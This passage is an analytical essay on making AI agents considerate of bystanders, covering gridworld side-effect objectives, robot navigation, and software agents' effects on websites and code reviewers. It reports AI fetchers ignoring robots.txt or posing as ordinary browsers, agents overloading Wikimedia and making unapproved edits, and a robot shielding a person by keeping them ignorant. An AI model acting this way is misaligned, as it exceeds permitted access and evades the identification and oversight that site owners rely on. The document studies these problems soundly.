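- Losses only: F = Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state before the agent started

The first two reward the agent both for helping people and for not harming them, while the third doesn't reward it for leaving anyone better off than they were at the start. A designer can also give each person a separate weight, or count only the person who ends up worst off.

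Because the extra term applies only at the end, an agent that expects a penalty may do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the average version if every step has a negative reward, later rewards count in full and the task can always be finished. Under those conditions, an agent that never finished would accumulate negative reward without limit.

### A trolley in a doorway

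Suppose an agent has finished with the trolley. Leaving it in the doorway earns 10 points, and moving it earns 9 because of the extra effort. Somebody will need the doorway with a probability of 0.4, and would lose 5 points if the trolley were there. With α₁ and γ at 1, and w as the weight on others, leaving the trolley scores

10 − w × 0.4 × 5 = 10 − 2w

and moving it scores 9. The agent moves the trolley once w is above 0.5.

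| Version of F | Score for leaving it | Score for moving it | Agent moves it when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 − 2w | 9 | Above 0.5 |
| Worst case | 10 − 5w | 9 | Above 0.2 |
| Losses only, doorway clear at the start | 10 − 2w | 9 | Above 0.5 |
| Losses only, trolley already in the doorway | 10 − 2w | 9 − 2w | Never |

The worst-case version ignores how likely the loss is, so its threshold would still be 0.2 if only one person in a thousand needed the door. This would protect the wheelchair user at the kerb ramp, whose rare but serious wait hardly affected the average delay. It could also make an agent do a lot of extra work for needs that almost never arise. In the last row, the agent leaves the trolley because it did not cause the obstruction. Leaving the trolley is not a side effect in the strict sense, though a considerate person might move it anyway.

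The result also depends on the agent's guesses. If it estimates the probability at 0.1 when it is really 0.4, it leaves the trolley at any weight below 2. At a weight of 1, it would then save itself one point, while others would lose two on average. Alamdari and colleagues list such errors among the limitations of their method. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, so a weight of 1 need not mean equal concern.

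### Kitchens, keys and a garden

Alamdari and colleagues ran their experiments in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In four of them, one agent prepared food and another used the kitchen afterwards. They compared their average version with an ordinary agent and with a method based on work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent considers only what it could do itself in future. Each cell of the table gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next one.

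| Problem for the next agent | Ordinary agent | Considers its own future | Considers the next agent's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| It is allergic to peanuts | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| It is short and needs the salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| It needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

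The agent that considered its own future cleaned up the peanuts well enough for itself but not for somebody with an allergy, and it might put the salt on a shelf that the next agent struggled to reach. A delivery robot that could climb kerbs would make the same mistake if it considered only how a blocked ramp would affect its own future trips. However, the considerate agent in these kitchen tests knew exactly what the next agent wanted and could do, so the tests show that the objective works with correct information, but not that an agent could obtain that information.

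Other tests varied the weight the agent gave to other people's goals. In one, five people might later need the key to a mail room, but not all of them could enter every place where the agent could leave it. With a weight of 1, the agent chose the nearest place, which two of them could reach. With a weight of 5, it chose a place that four could reach. It walked to the common area, which was open to everyone, only when the weight was 25, so the person with the least access was the last to benefit.

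A high weight on one person can also make things worse for others. In another test, one agent had a garden on the shortest path to an exit and lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. The acting agent walked around the garden when its weight on the owner was 1, but at a weight of 10 it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

In a preprint of the paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also tested two agents working at the same time. Each had to make a box, and they shared the only key to the factory.

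| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points a weight of just over 1/90. Any weight from there up to 1 produces the same behaviour, so a designer doesn't need to choose the weight very precisely when a small effort prevents a large loss. The range is this wide partly because the team set the penalty for being left without the key at 100 points.

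### Changes to what people believe

An agent can also affect people by changing what they know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) ext

ends the objective to cover this by replacing V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed. Two people in the same kitchen can then have different values of V because only one of them saw where the robot put the plates.

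In a simulated kitchen, a robot took utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The simulated person could not see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot. An ordinary robot put everything in the nearer cupboard, so a person looking for dishes lost seven extra points. A person whose routine was to check only one cupboard never found the dishes. The robot with the new objective used four points to put everything back where the person expected it. In another test, it took a longer path to avoid knocking over a "Wet Floor" sign, so the person did not slip.

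The last test is less reassuring because the robot protected the person by keeping them ignorant. A cupboard contained expired food that the person would eat if they saw it, so the robot closed the door. The objective has no term for truth, so a person's false belief counts against the robot only if it lowers the person's expected reward. Klassen and colleagues recognise this and call for methods that represent beliefs directly.

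### Comparison with robot planning

A comfort cost map and the considerate objective both add the agent's own costs to a weighted estimate of other people's costs, and both depend on a model of those people. Someone usually has to set the weights by hand.

| | Human-aware robot planning | Considerate objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to others | Discomfort, and sometimes delay | Loss of future reward or of things they could do |
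| Model of people | Where they are, where they are going and how they move | What they may want and how they act to get it |
| Period covered | The encounter | The time after the agent has finished |
| Reactions to the agent | Interaction-aware planners predict them during the encounter | Others respond to the state the agent leaves behind |
| Readable conduct | Legibility rewards an early, correct guess about the robot's goal | Beliefs matter only if they change a person's later reward |
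| Lasting changes | Usually left out | Included |

The main form of the considerate objective would let a robot startle everyone in a corridor, as long as they could all still reach their destinations afterwards. A comfort planner would avoid startling them but might leave the trolley in the door. A designer could penalise both discomfort and obstruction. Suppose moving the trolley now means squeezing past a woman, which causes 1.5 points of discomfort, while waiting until she has gone lowers the agent's score by half a point. With every weight at 1, leaving the trolley scores 8, moving it at once scores 7.5, and waiting before moving it scores 8.5.

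The two models treat people's reactions more similarly than it seems. In the box-making test, the second agent followed fixed rules, but one of them was to wait for the key if it was missing. The pedestrians in SICNav also react to the robot by a fixed rule. Neither model allows for a person who learns from the encounter and behaves differently next time.

Robotics also gives social norms a more direct role. Francis and colleagues made following them one of their eight principles. When Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues restated their objective in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), they treated norms as possible tools or by-products, not requirements. An agent following that approach would keep left in a Japanese corridor because this leaves people better off, if its model included the trouble caused by keeping right.

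*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) ranks the objectives instead of combining them in a weighted sum, with side effects as the secondary objective. Under a strict ranking like this, the agent would always leave the trolley in the doorway, because 10 is more than 9 and other people's losses would matter only in a tie. Ranking other people's losses first would cause the opposite problem, since any chance of a loss, however small, would outweigh the task.

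Sakamoto and Takeuchi (2026), in *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others*, define consideration as a rate of adjustment. Their virtual robot hands out objects and uses a person's movements to estimate how much that person wants contact. Its own wish to approach, c, then changes by

Δc = −ψ(â − c)

where â is the estimate. The paper prints the minus sign, but describes an adjustment that closes the gap between the two, which would require ψ(â − c). A larger ψ makes the robot give up sooner on somebody who isn't interested.

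Twenty-three students walked past this robot in virtual reality. At the lowest ψ, they strayed further from a direct path, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is straight, compared with 0.21 and 0.22 at the higher settings. When they wanted an object, the robot came to meet them at every setting, so more consideration didn't make it noticeably less useful to them. The analysis treated 54 trials as separate groups although some students did several, so the statistics overstate how certain the differences are. The model also covers only the encounter itself.

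### Where the value functions come from

Alamdari and colleagues left open how an agent would get a realistic list of what others value. Klassen and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which roboticists already use to infer cost functions from recordings of people walking. The method would need examples of people pursuing the goals in question, and a recording of someone walking through a doorway doesn't show how much they would mind finding it blocked.

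An agent can also put itself in the other person's place. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that learn a model of their own rewards and apply it to what happens to others. This method needs no access to anyone else's rewards, but it estimates them correctly only if the agent and the other person want the same things. The peanut test shows how the method can fail.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) also used the agent's own experience. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent could learn that being trapped was bad by falling into a vat itself. The team combined a penalty for side effects with a reward for improving another's situation. With the penalty alone, the agent almost never rescued anybody, because a rescue meant breaking a vat.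 With both terms, it rescued the trapped person in more than 99% of runs.

However, the penalty did little to limit damage during a rescue. In the scene where a detour would spare a second vat, 52% of vats survived with both the penalty and the empathy term, and 56% with the empathy term alone. The penalty worked well in a simple scene with nobody to rescue, where it raised the survival rate from about 4% to more than 99%.

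### Tests outside small simulated worlds

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar weighted sum with 30 human players of *Honor of Kings*, a commercial game between teams of five. Each person played alongside four agents. Players surveyed for the study said that, besides winning, they wanted a high personal score, a part in the action, spectacular moments and resources.

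Adding the human player's rewards to the agents' own worked badly in simulated games. The agents followed the player around throughout the match and won far less often. They were being rewarded for things the player would have achieved without them. The researchers therefore estimated how well the player would do beside ordinary agents, and rewarded only improvements on that baseline. Measuring how much a robot delays a pedestrian requires a similar baseline.

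With the improved agents, the best players' average personal score rose from 8.86 to 10.28, and less skilled players' rose from 7.44 to 9.10. Both groups also did better on the other three personal goals, and most players preferred these teammates. The share of matches won fell from 52% to 46.7% for the best players and from 34% to 30% for the less skilled players. If each group played 150 matches with each kind of agent, as the percentages suggest, the two groups together would have won 14 fewer matches out of 300 with the improved agents. A drop that small could easily be chance, although the win rate also fell slightly in the simulated games.

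This is much stronger evidence than a gridworld can provide that the weighted sum can work with real people. But the players were teammates who had told the designers what they wanted, which bystanders usually haven't done. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to the bystander's position, with language-model agents whose favours could harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

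## What carries over to software and language-model agents

The team that the favours could harm was absent and had no say in what the agents did. People affected by language-model agents are often in this position, because an agent reaches them through their servers, files and inboxes without meeting them in person.

Suppose a man asks an agent to organise a conference trip for his department. The agent reads 60 web pages, emails two hotels, moves a meeting in a shared calendar and edits a budget spreadsheet. The man is its user, like the resident who ordered a parcel. Its bystanders include the people who run the websites, the hotel clerks who answer the emails, the colleagues whose meeting has moved and the accountant who opens the spreadsheet next week. If the agent's requests slow a website down, the site's other visitors are bystanders too. When an agent writes software, anyone who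 has to review the code is also a bystander.

Each robotics method has a possible counterpart for such agents, but some counterparts rest on direct evidence and others only on analogy.

| Robotics method | Counterpart for a software agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of the way | Following the rules that site owners publish for bots | Direct measurements of whether bots follow them |
| Comfort costs | Putting a price on each request, interruption or review | Data on server load and code review, but the prices are proposals |
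| Predicting movement | Forecasting the load on a server or a review queue | Analogy |
| Planning for reactions | Allowing for how site owners and reviewers respond | Analogy |
| Learning from behaviour | Learning from a user's habits when to offer help | A working email assistant, which learned only about its user |
| Legible movement | Identifying the agent and previewing its actions | Measurements of identification, and a design example for previews |
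| Avoiding freezing | Limiting requests for permission | Analogy with code review |

### Keep-out rules on the web

RHINO's builders drew imaginary obstacles on its map to keep it away from the stairs. Since 1994, website owners have had a similar tool, a text file called robots.txt that lists the pages bots should not visit. Many owners also use it to request a minimum delay between page visits. RHINO could not plan a path through its imaginary obstacles, but robots.txt is not legally binding and works only if a bot's operator chooses to follow it.

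*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested how well robots.txt works on a busy university website, using three sets of rules for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the second allowed most bots into only one section, and the third barred most bots from the whole site. For the first, the table gives the share of waits that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two, it gives the share of requests that went to permitted addresses.

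| Kind of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine categories | 62% | 31% | 26% |

On average, bots followed the stricter rules less often. Many bots already waited 30 seconds before the delay rule existed, so the high figures for the delay are not all due to obedience. Headless browsers, which run without a screen, did worst. Scrapers commonly use them, and most do not identify themselves as known bots.

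In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file containing the rules. On other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reliably checked the file again within a week, so an owner who adds a rule to stop an overload may wait days for it to take effect. An owner who wants to admit search engines but exclude AI bots also has to know the AI bots' names, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) lists 63.

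The figures for AI assistants match those for a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues recorded that OpenAI promised the bot would respect robots.txt. OpenAI now says that because a person starts each request, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI search services about pages on two test websites and examined the sites' logs. ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. Anthropic's fetcher had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser, so the team could not have traced a request for the file to it.

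Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not follow robots.txt, but both test sites allowed every bot to visit every page, so no bot could have visited a forbidden page. The conclusion is less certain for xAI than for OpenAI, where it is fairly safe because a bot that has not read the file cannot follow its rules unless it gets them some other way.

OpenAI's position is fairly reasonable, since the man planning the trip could have opened the same pages in a browser, and browsers do not check robots.txt. However, he would probably have opened five of them, not 60. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), crawling triggered by users' actions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, so the exemption covers far more traffic than it used to. It would make sense to treat rules differently according to their purpose, but robots.txt does not record the reason for a rule. A limit that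 protects a server from overload should apply whoever starts the request, whereas a ban on collecting training data is less relevant to somebody who wants to know a hotel's check-in time.

Following a rule can also benefit the bot. *Expand robots.txt to stop pages robots are getting stuck in* (Norman, March 2026) describes bots that requested every page of some long lists on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. Each new item shifted the page boundaries, so a returning bot could try to scan the whole list again. Norman proposed adding these lists to robots.txt, along with search and login pages that bots had no use for.

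### The load on other people's servers

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers. Requests for less popular pages go to a core data centre, which is more expensive. People mostly read the same popular pages, while bots request every page, popular or not. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

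The extra load from bots matters most when people also need the servers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, and quite a few people played a 90-minute video of a presidential debate. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say Wikimedia can normally handle such peaks, but bots had used up some of the spare capacity. Demand for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated downloads.

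A simple model of a queue shows why the timing of a request matters so much. If a server can answer μ requests per second, and λ arrive per second at random, the average response time is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

and one extra request adds a total delay of λ / (μ − λ)² seconds for everybody else. The table applies this to a server that can answer 100 requests per second.

| Requests per second | Average response time | Delay that one more request causes others |
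|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.03 s | 0.08 s |
| 80 | 0.05 s | 0.2 s |
| 90 | 0.10 s | 0.9 s |
| 98 | 0.50 s | 24.5 s |

A software agent could use the figures in the last column as penalties in its cost map. If other people's time counts as much as the user's, the agent should make its user wait ten seconds when this spares others 24.5 seconds and the rush will be over by then, but not when it spares them only 0.9 seconds.

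An agent cannot see how busy a server is, but the server can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long to wait before retrying. Chen and colleagues attached a ten-second Retry-After to two kinds of error message. None of the services waited ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too soon after one of the errors and did not retry after the other. Anthropic's gave up after a single failure, which avoided adding load to the server but left the user without an answer. xAI's sent several overlapping requests, as usual. A single retry after ten seconds would have limited the load on the server and given the user another chance at an answer.

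xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, compared with one each for the other two. It also read only the first half megabyte of a long page, although the server sent the whole page each time. Six requests for a two-megabyte page would therefore make the server send 12 megabytes for an answer based on half a megabyte.

In October 2026, Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) described a more serious case. Agents sent millions of requests to the foundation's sites and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a tool for searching a database of facts. The foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents and says the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The agents also edited its wikis without the approval that bots need, mostly in test areas that general readers do not see. OpenAI said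 it was investigating and working with the foundation, according to Entrevue's *Des agents IA d’OpenAI ont submergé Wikipedia de millions de requêtes* (2026).

Smaller institutions have had similar trouble. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) describes reports from late 2024 that bot traffic had strained, and sometimes overwhelmed, online heritage collections.

Site owners can reduce the load by offering another route, just as a building manager might give a robot its own lift. Wikimedia publishes bulk copies of its text for this reason, but a commenter on the article by Mueller and colleagues pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its images and videos for more than a decade. Its updated policy limited media downloads to 25 megabits per second. If the 144 million files averaged four megabytes each, copying them all at that speed would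 take almost six years. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material already available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. A better route would help operators willing to use it, but Wikimedia would still need limits for the rest.

Agents can also reduce the load on sites by reusing pages. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another, which saves the site a request. But the second customer can get a wrong answer as a result. After a page changed, Anthropic's and xAI's services could give outdated answers for a day or more. Anthropic's service also reused errors. If a page had failed once, the service kept reporting it as broken for up to 11 hours after its owner had fixed it.

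### The price of an interruption

It is harder to put a value on a user's attention than on server time. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which Mutlu's teaching slides call the foundational framework for proactive systems, gives an early method. Horvitz built LookOut, an email assistant that estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting after reading a message. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

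LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected value of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

where each u is the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The same formula gives the value of asking and of doing nothing.

Suppose that when the user wants the LookOut assistant to act, acting is worth 1, asking first is worth 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 0.4. When the user doesn't want it to act, the values are 0.2, 0.6, and 0.8. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants it to act is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 80%, and act if it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action might be worth 0 and an unwanted question 0.4. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability is below 44%.

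Horvitz's formula includes only the user's attention, but a designer could extend it to bystanders. Suppose the action would also take up a colleague's time, and the designer subtracts 0.2 for that on the same scale. The value of acting falls, and so does the value of asking in cases where the user would say yes, because the agent would then act.

| Situation | Do nothing | Ask the user | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
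| Ordinary | Below 29% | 29% to 80% | Above 80% |
| The user is concentrating | Below 44% | 44% to 80% | Above 80% |
| The action takes up a colleague's time | Below 40% | 40% to 86% | Above 86% |

The proposed extension is based on an analogy with the weighted objectives for robots and shares their weakness. LookOut learned what its user wanted by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar, but it had no such record for the colleague.

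Timing matters as well as probability. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before they used the calendar, and found that this time increased with message length, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly, and if the user didn't respond, it apologised and disappeared. These measurements support the timing rule, but Horvitz does not report comparing people's work with and without the assistant.

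### Reviewing what agents produce

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared codebase as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. The company had roughly reached that goal by April 2026.

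The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
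| A person approved it without comment | About 50 | About 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

These counts are approximate because they come from applying the company's percentages to its growth in volume. They suggest that people kept reviewing carefully. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Most of the additional code was approved without comment or got no human review. The company relied more on automated review, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

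He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. Their measures would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody fully understands. They also studied only one company, which chose to adopt AI and benefited from the extra output.

Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may use and propose changes to, and they can get little in return for reviewing those changes. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests and pressure from low-effort AI submissions by newcomers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the extra load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Agents can also target a maintainer, as in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes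 agents that took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders during testing.

A considerate coding agent could weigh the benefit of a change against the time it takes to review. Suppose it can fix a bug with a 20-line change that takes four minutes to review, or by rewriting the whole file, which takes 30. The extra benefit of the rewrite should be worth at least the additional 26 minutes of review. An agent could also check how many of its earlier changes are still waiting for review and hold back new ones until the queue is shorter. Data from He and colleagues show the need for such limits, but their study did not test them.

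### Announcing and previewing actions

In software, legibility can mean showing the user a preview of what an agent is about to do, or letting a bystander identify whose agent it is.

In its manual mode, LookOut could put a red tick on its icon when it would have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to preview the action. A busy user could ignore the tick, unlike a robot's spoken announcement.

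When an agent's action will affect other people, the preview shown to the user should include them. If the agent has put 200 addresses in the recipient field, the prompt "Send the email?" gives the user very little information. "Send this to 200 people, 180 of whom have never heard from you?" might make him reconsider. The recipients see nothing until the message arrives. Including them in the preview is also a proposal by analogy, based on the finding that a path legible to one observer may not be legible to another.

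Whether an agent identifies itself is easier to measure. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers gave their own names, while xAI's used the names of ordinary browsers. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed much of an unexpected rise in visits in May and June 2025 to bots designed to look human.

A delivery robot loses little by showing which way it will turn, but a bot that identifies itself may lose access to websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that site owners completely banned AI crawlers more often than any other kind of bot, and that one large network blocks agents by default on some pages with ads. Operators who hide a bot's identity therefore gain an advantage over those who disclose it.

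Wikimedia has tried to reverse this incentive. In March 2026, about a third of the requests to its APIs came from unidentified sources. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) describes low limits for these requests and higher limits for developers who identify themselves. A name alone proves little, because a bot can copy someone else's. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes proposals for signed requests, which would let a site check who sent them.

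### Asking permission too often

An agent that stops for approval before every step is like a robot that freezes because every path looks unsafe. A waiting agent usually obstructs people less than a robot stopped in a corridor, but it can still get in their way. If an agent planning a trip puts a hold on a hotel's last 12 rooms and then waits overnight for its user to approve the price, nobody else can book them, so it should ask before placing the hold.

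Frequent requests also use up the attention people need to judge them. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one of which would harm somebody, and a careful person needs 20 seconds to judge each request. Checking every step takes almost 17 minutes. If the agent asks only about the five steps that affect other people or are hard to undo, checking takes less than two minutes. Asking about fewer steps protects people only if the harmful step is among them, so the agent has to recognise which steps affect others.

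The approvals without comments in He and colleagues' study are only indirect evidence for the worry that people who have too much to approve will stop reading. Reviewing code is a different task from answering an agent's questions, and a reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully.

An agent can use Horvitz's thresholds to limit its questions without dropping them. It should ask when it is unsure and the answer could change what it does, and stay silent when the interruption would do more harm than a mistake. As with robots, even a well-timed question to the user doesn't get the consent of other people affected. The user can accept a risk to his own files, but he cannot agree on behalf of the hotel clerk or the website's owner.

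### Where the comparison fails

A robot can usually detect the people it might inconvenience, even if it misjudges what they want. A software agent often has only a web page or an error message to go on, and neither shows that an engineer has had to leave dinner to deal with an overloaded server. The agent can look for indirect signs, such as slower responses, but it cannot plan around people it does not know about.

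The bystanders cannot see the agent either, and they have no easy way to step aside. For a site owner, the nearest equivalent to stepping aside is blocking the agent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, and only 38 of the 100 the team checked belonged to hosting providers. An owner who blocked the other networks might also shut out ordinary readers. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, asked for systems that let site owners identify agents and choose how to interact with them, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

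Interaction-aware planning depends on people responding within a second or two. Software can act much faster. When Chen and colleagues' test site sent fetchers into an endless loop of redirects, a single question led xAI's fetcher to make 57 to 77 requests. The people affected respond over weeks or months, for example by introducing limits or handing reviews to machines. A designer should therefore start by assuming that bystanders will not help, as with a robot near a school.

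The harm may also appear long after the task ends. The partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service lasted from 7 to 11 May 2026, but Wikimedia published its findings about OpenAI's agents on 5 October. An objective that values the state an agent leaves behind covers delayed harm in principle, but the agent would have to predict who will come later and what they will need.

The problem is worse for software agents because a company can run thousands of copies at once, while a robot can block only one doorway at a time. Each copy may send a harmless number of requests to a server, but together they can overload it. The company could coordinate the copies centrally, as was done with the Robox tour guides. Since AI companies already share fetched pages between customers, a shared request limit for each website seems feasible, although this is again a proposal.

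In other ways, being considerate should be easier for a software agent. It can usually wait ten seconds without blocking anyone, and it can often undo a change to a document completely. Its records are also more exact than a camera's estimate of how far a pedestrian had to swerve.

### Scoring effects on third parties

With those records, researchers can test how agents affect outsiders. Chen and colleagues released their test pages, code and data, so others can count how many requests an agent sends per question and check whether it reads robots.txt and waits when a server is overloaded. These tests measure the burden on site owners directly, but they do not cover emails, shared files or reviewing time.

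The favours experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* comes closer to measuring considerateness. It scores both the harm and the number of favours granted, so an agent cannot get a good overall result just by refusing everything. *Get In, Decide, Prove* tests how ready online shops are for agents and does not measure how considerate the agents are to shops.

Benchmarks for coding agents could include reviewing time in a similar way. Suppose one agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and each attempt takes a person 20 minutes to review, while another solves 85 and each attempt takes eight minutes. The first agent would rank higher by solved tasks alone, but it requires about 22 minutes of review per solved task, compared with about nine for the second.
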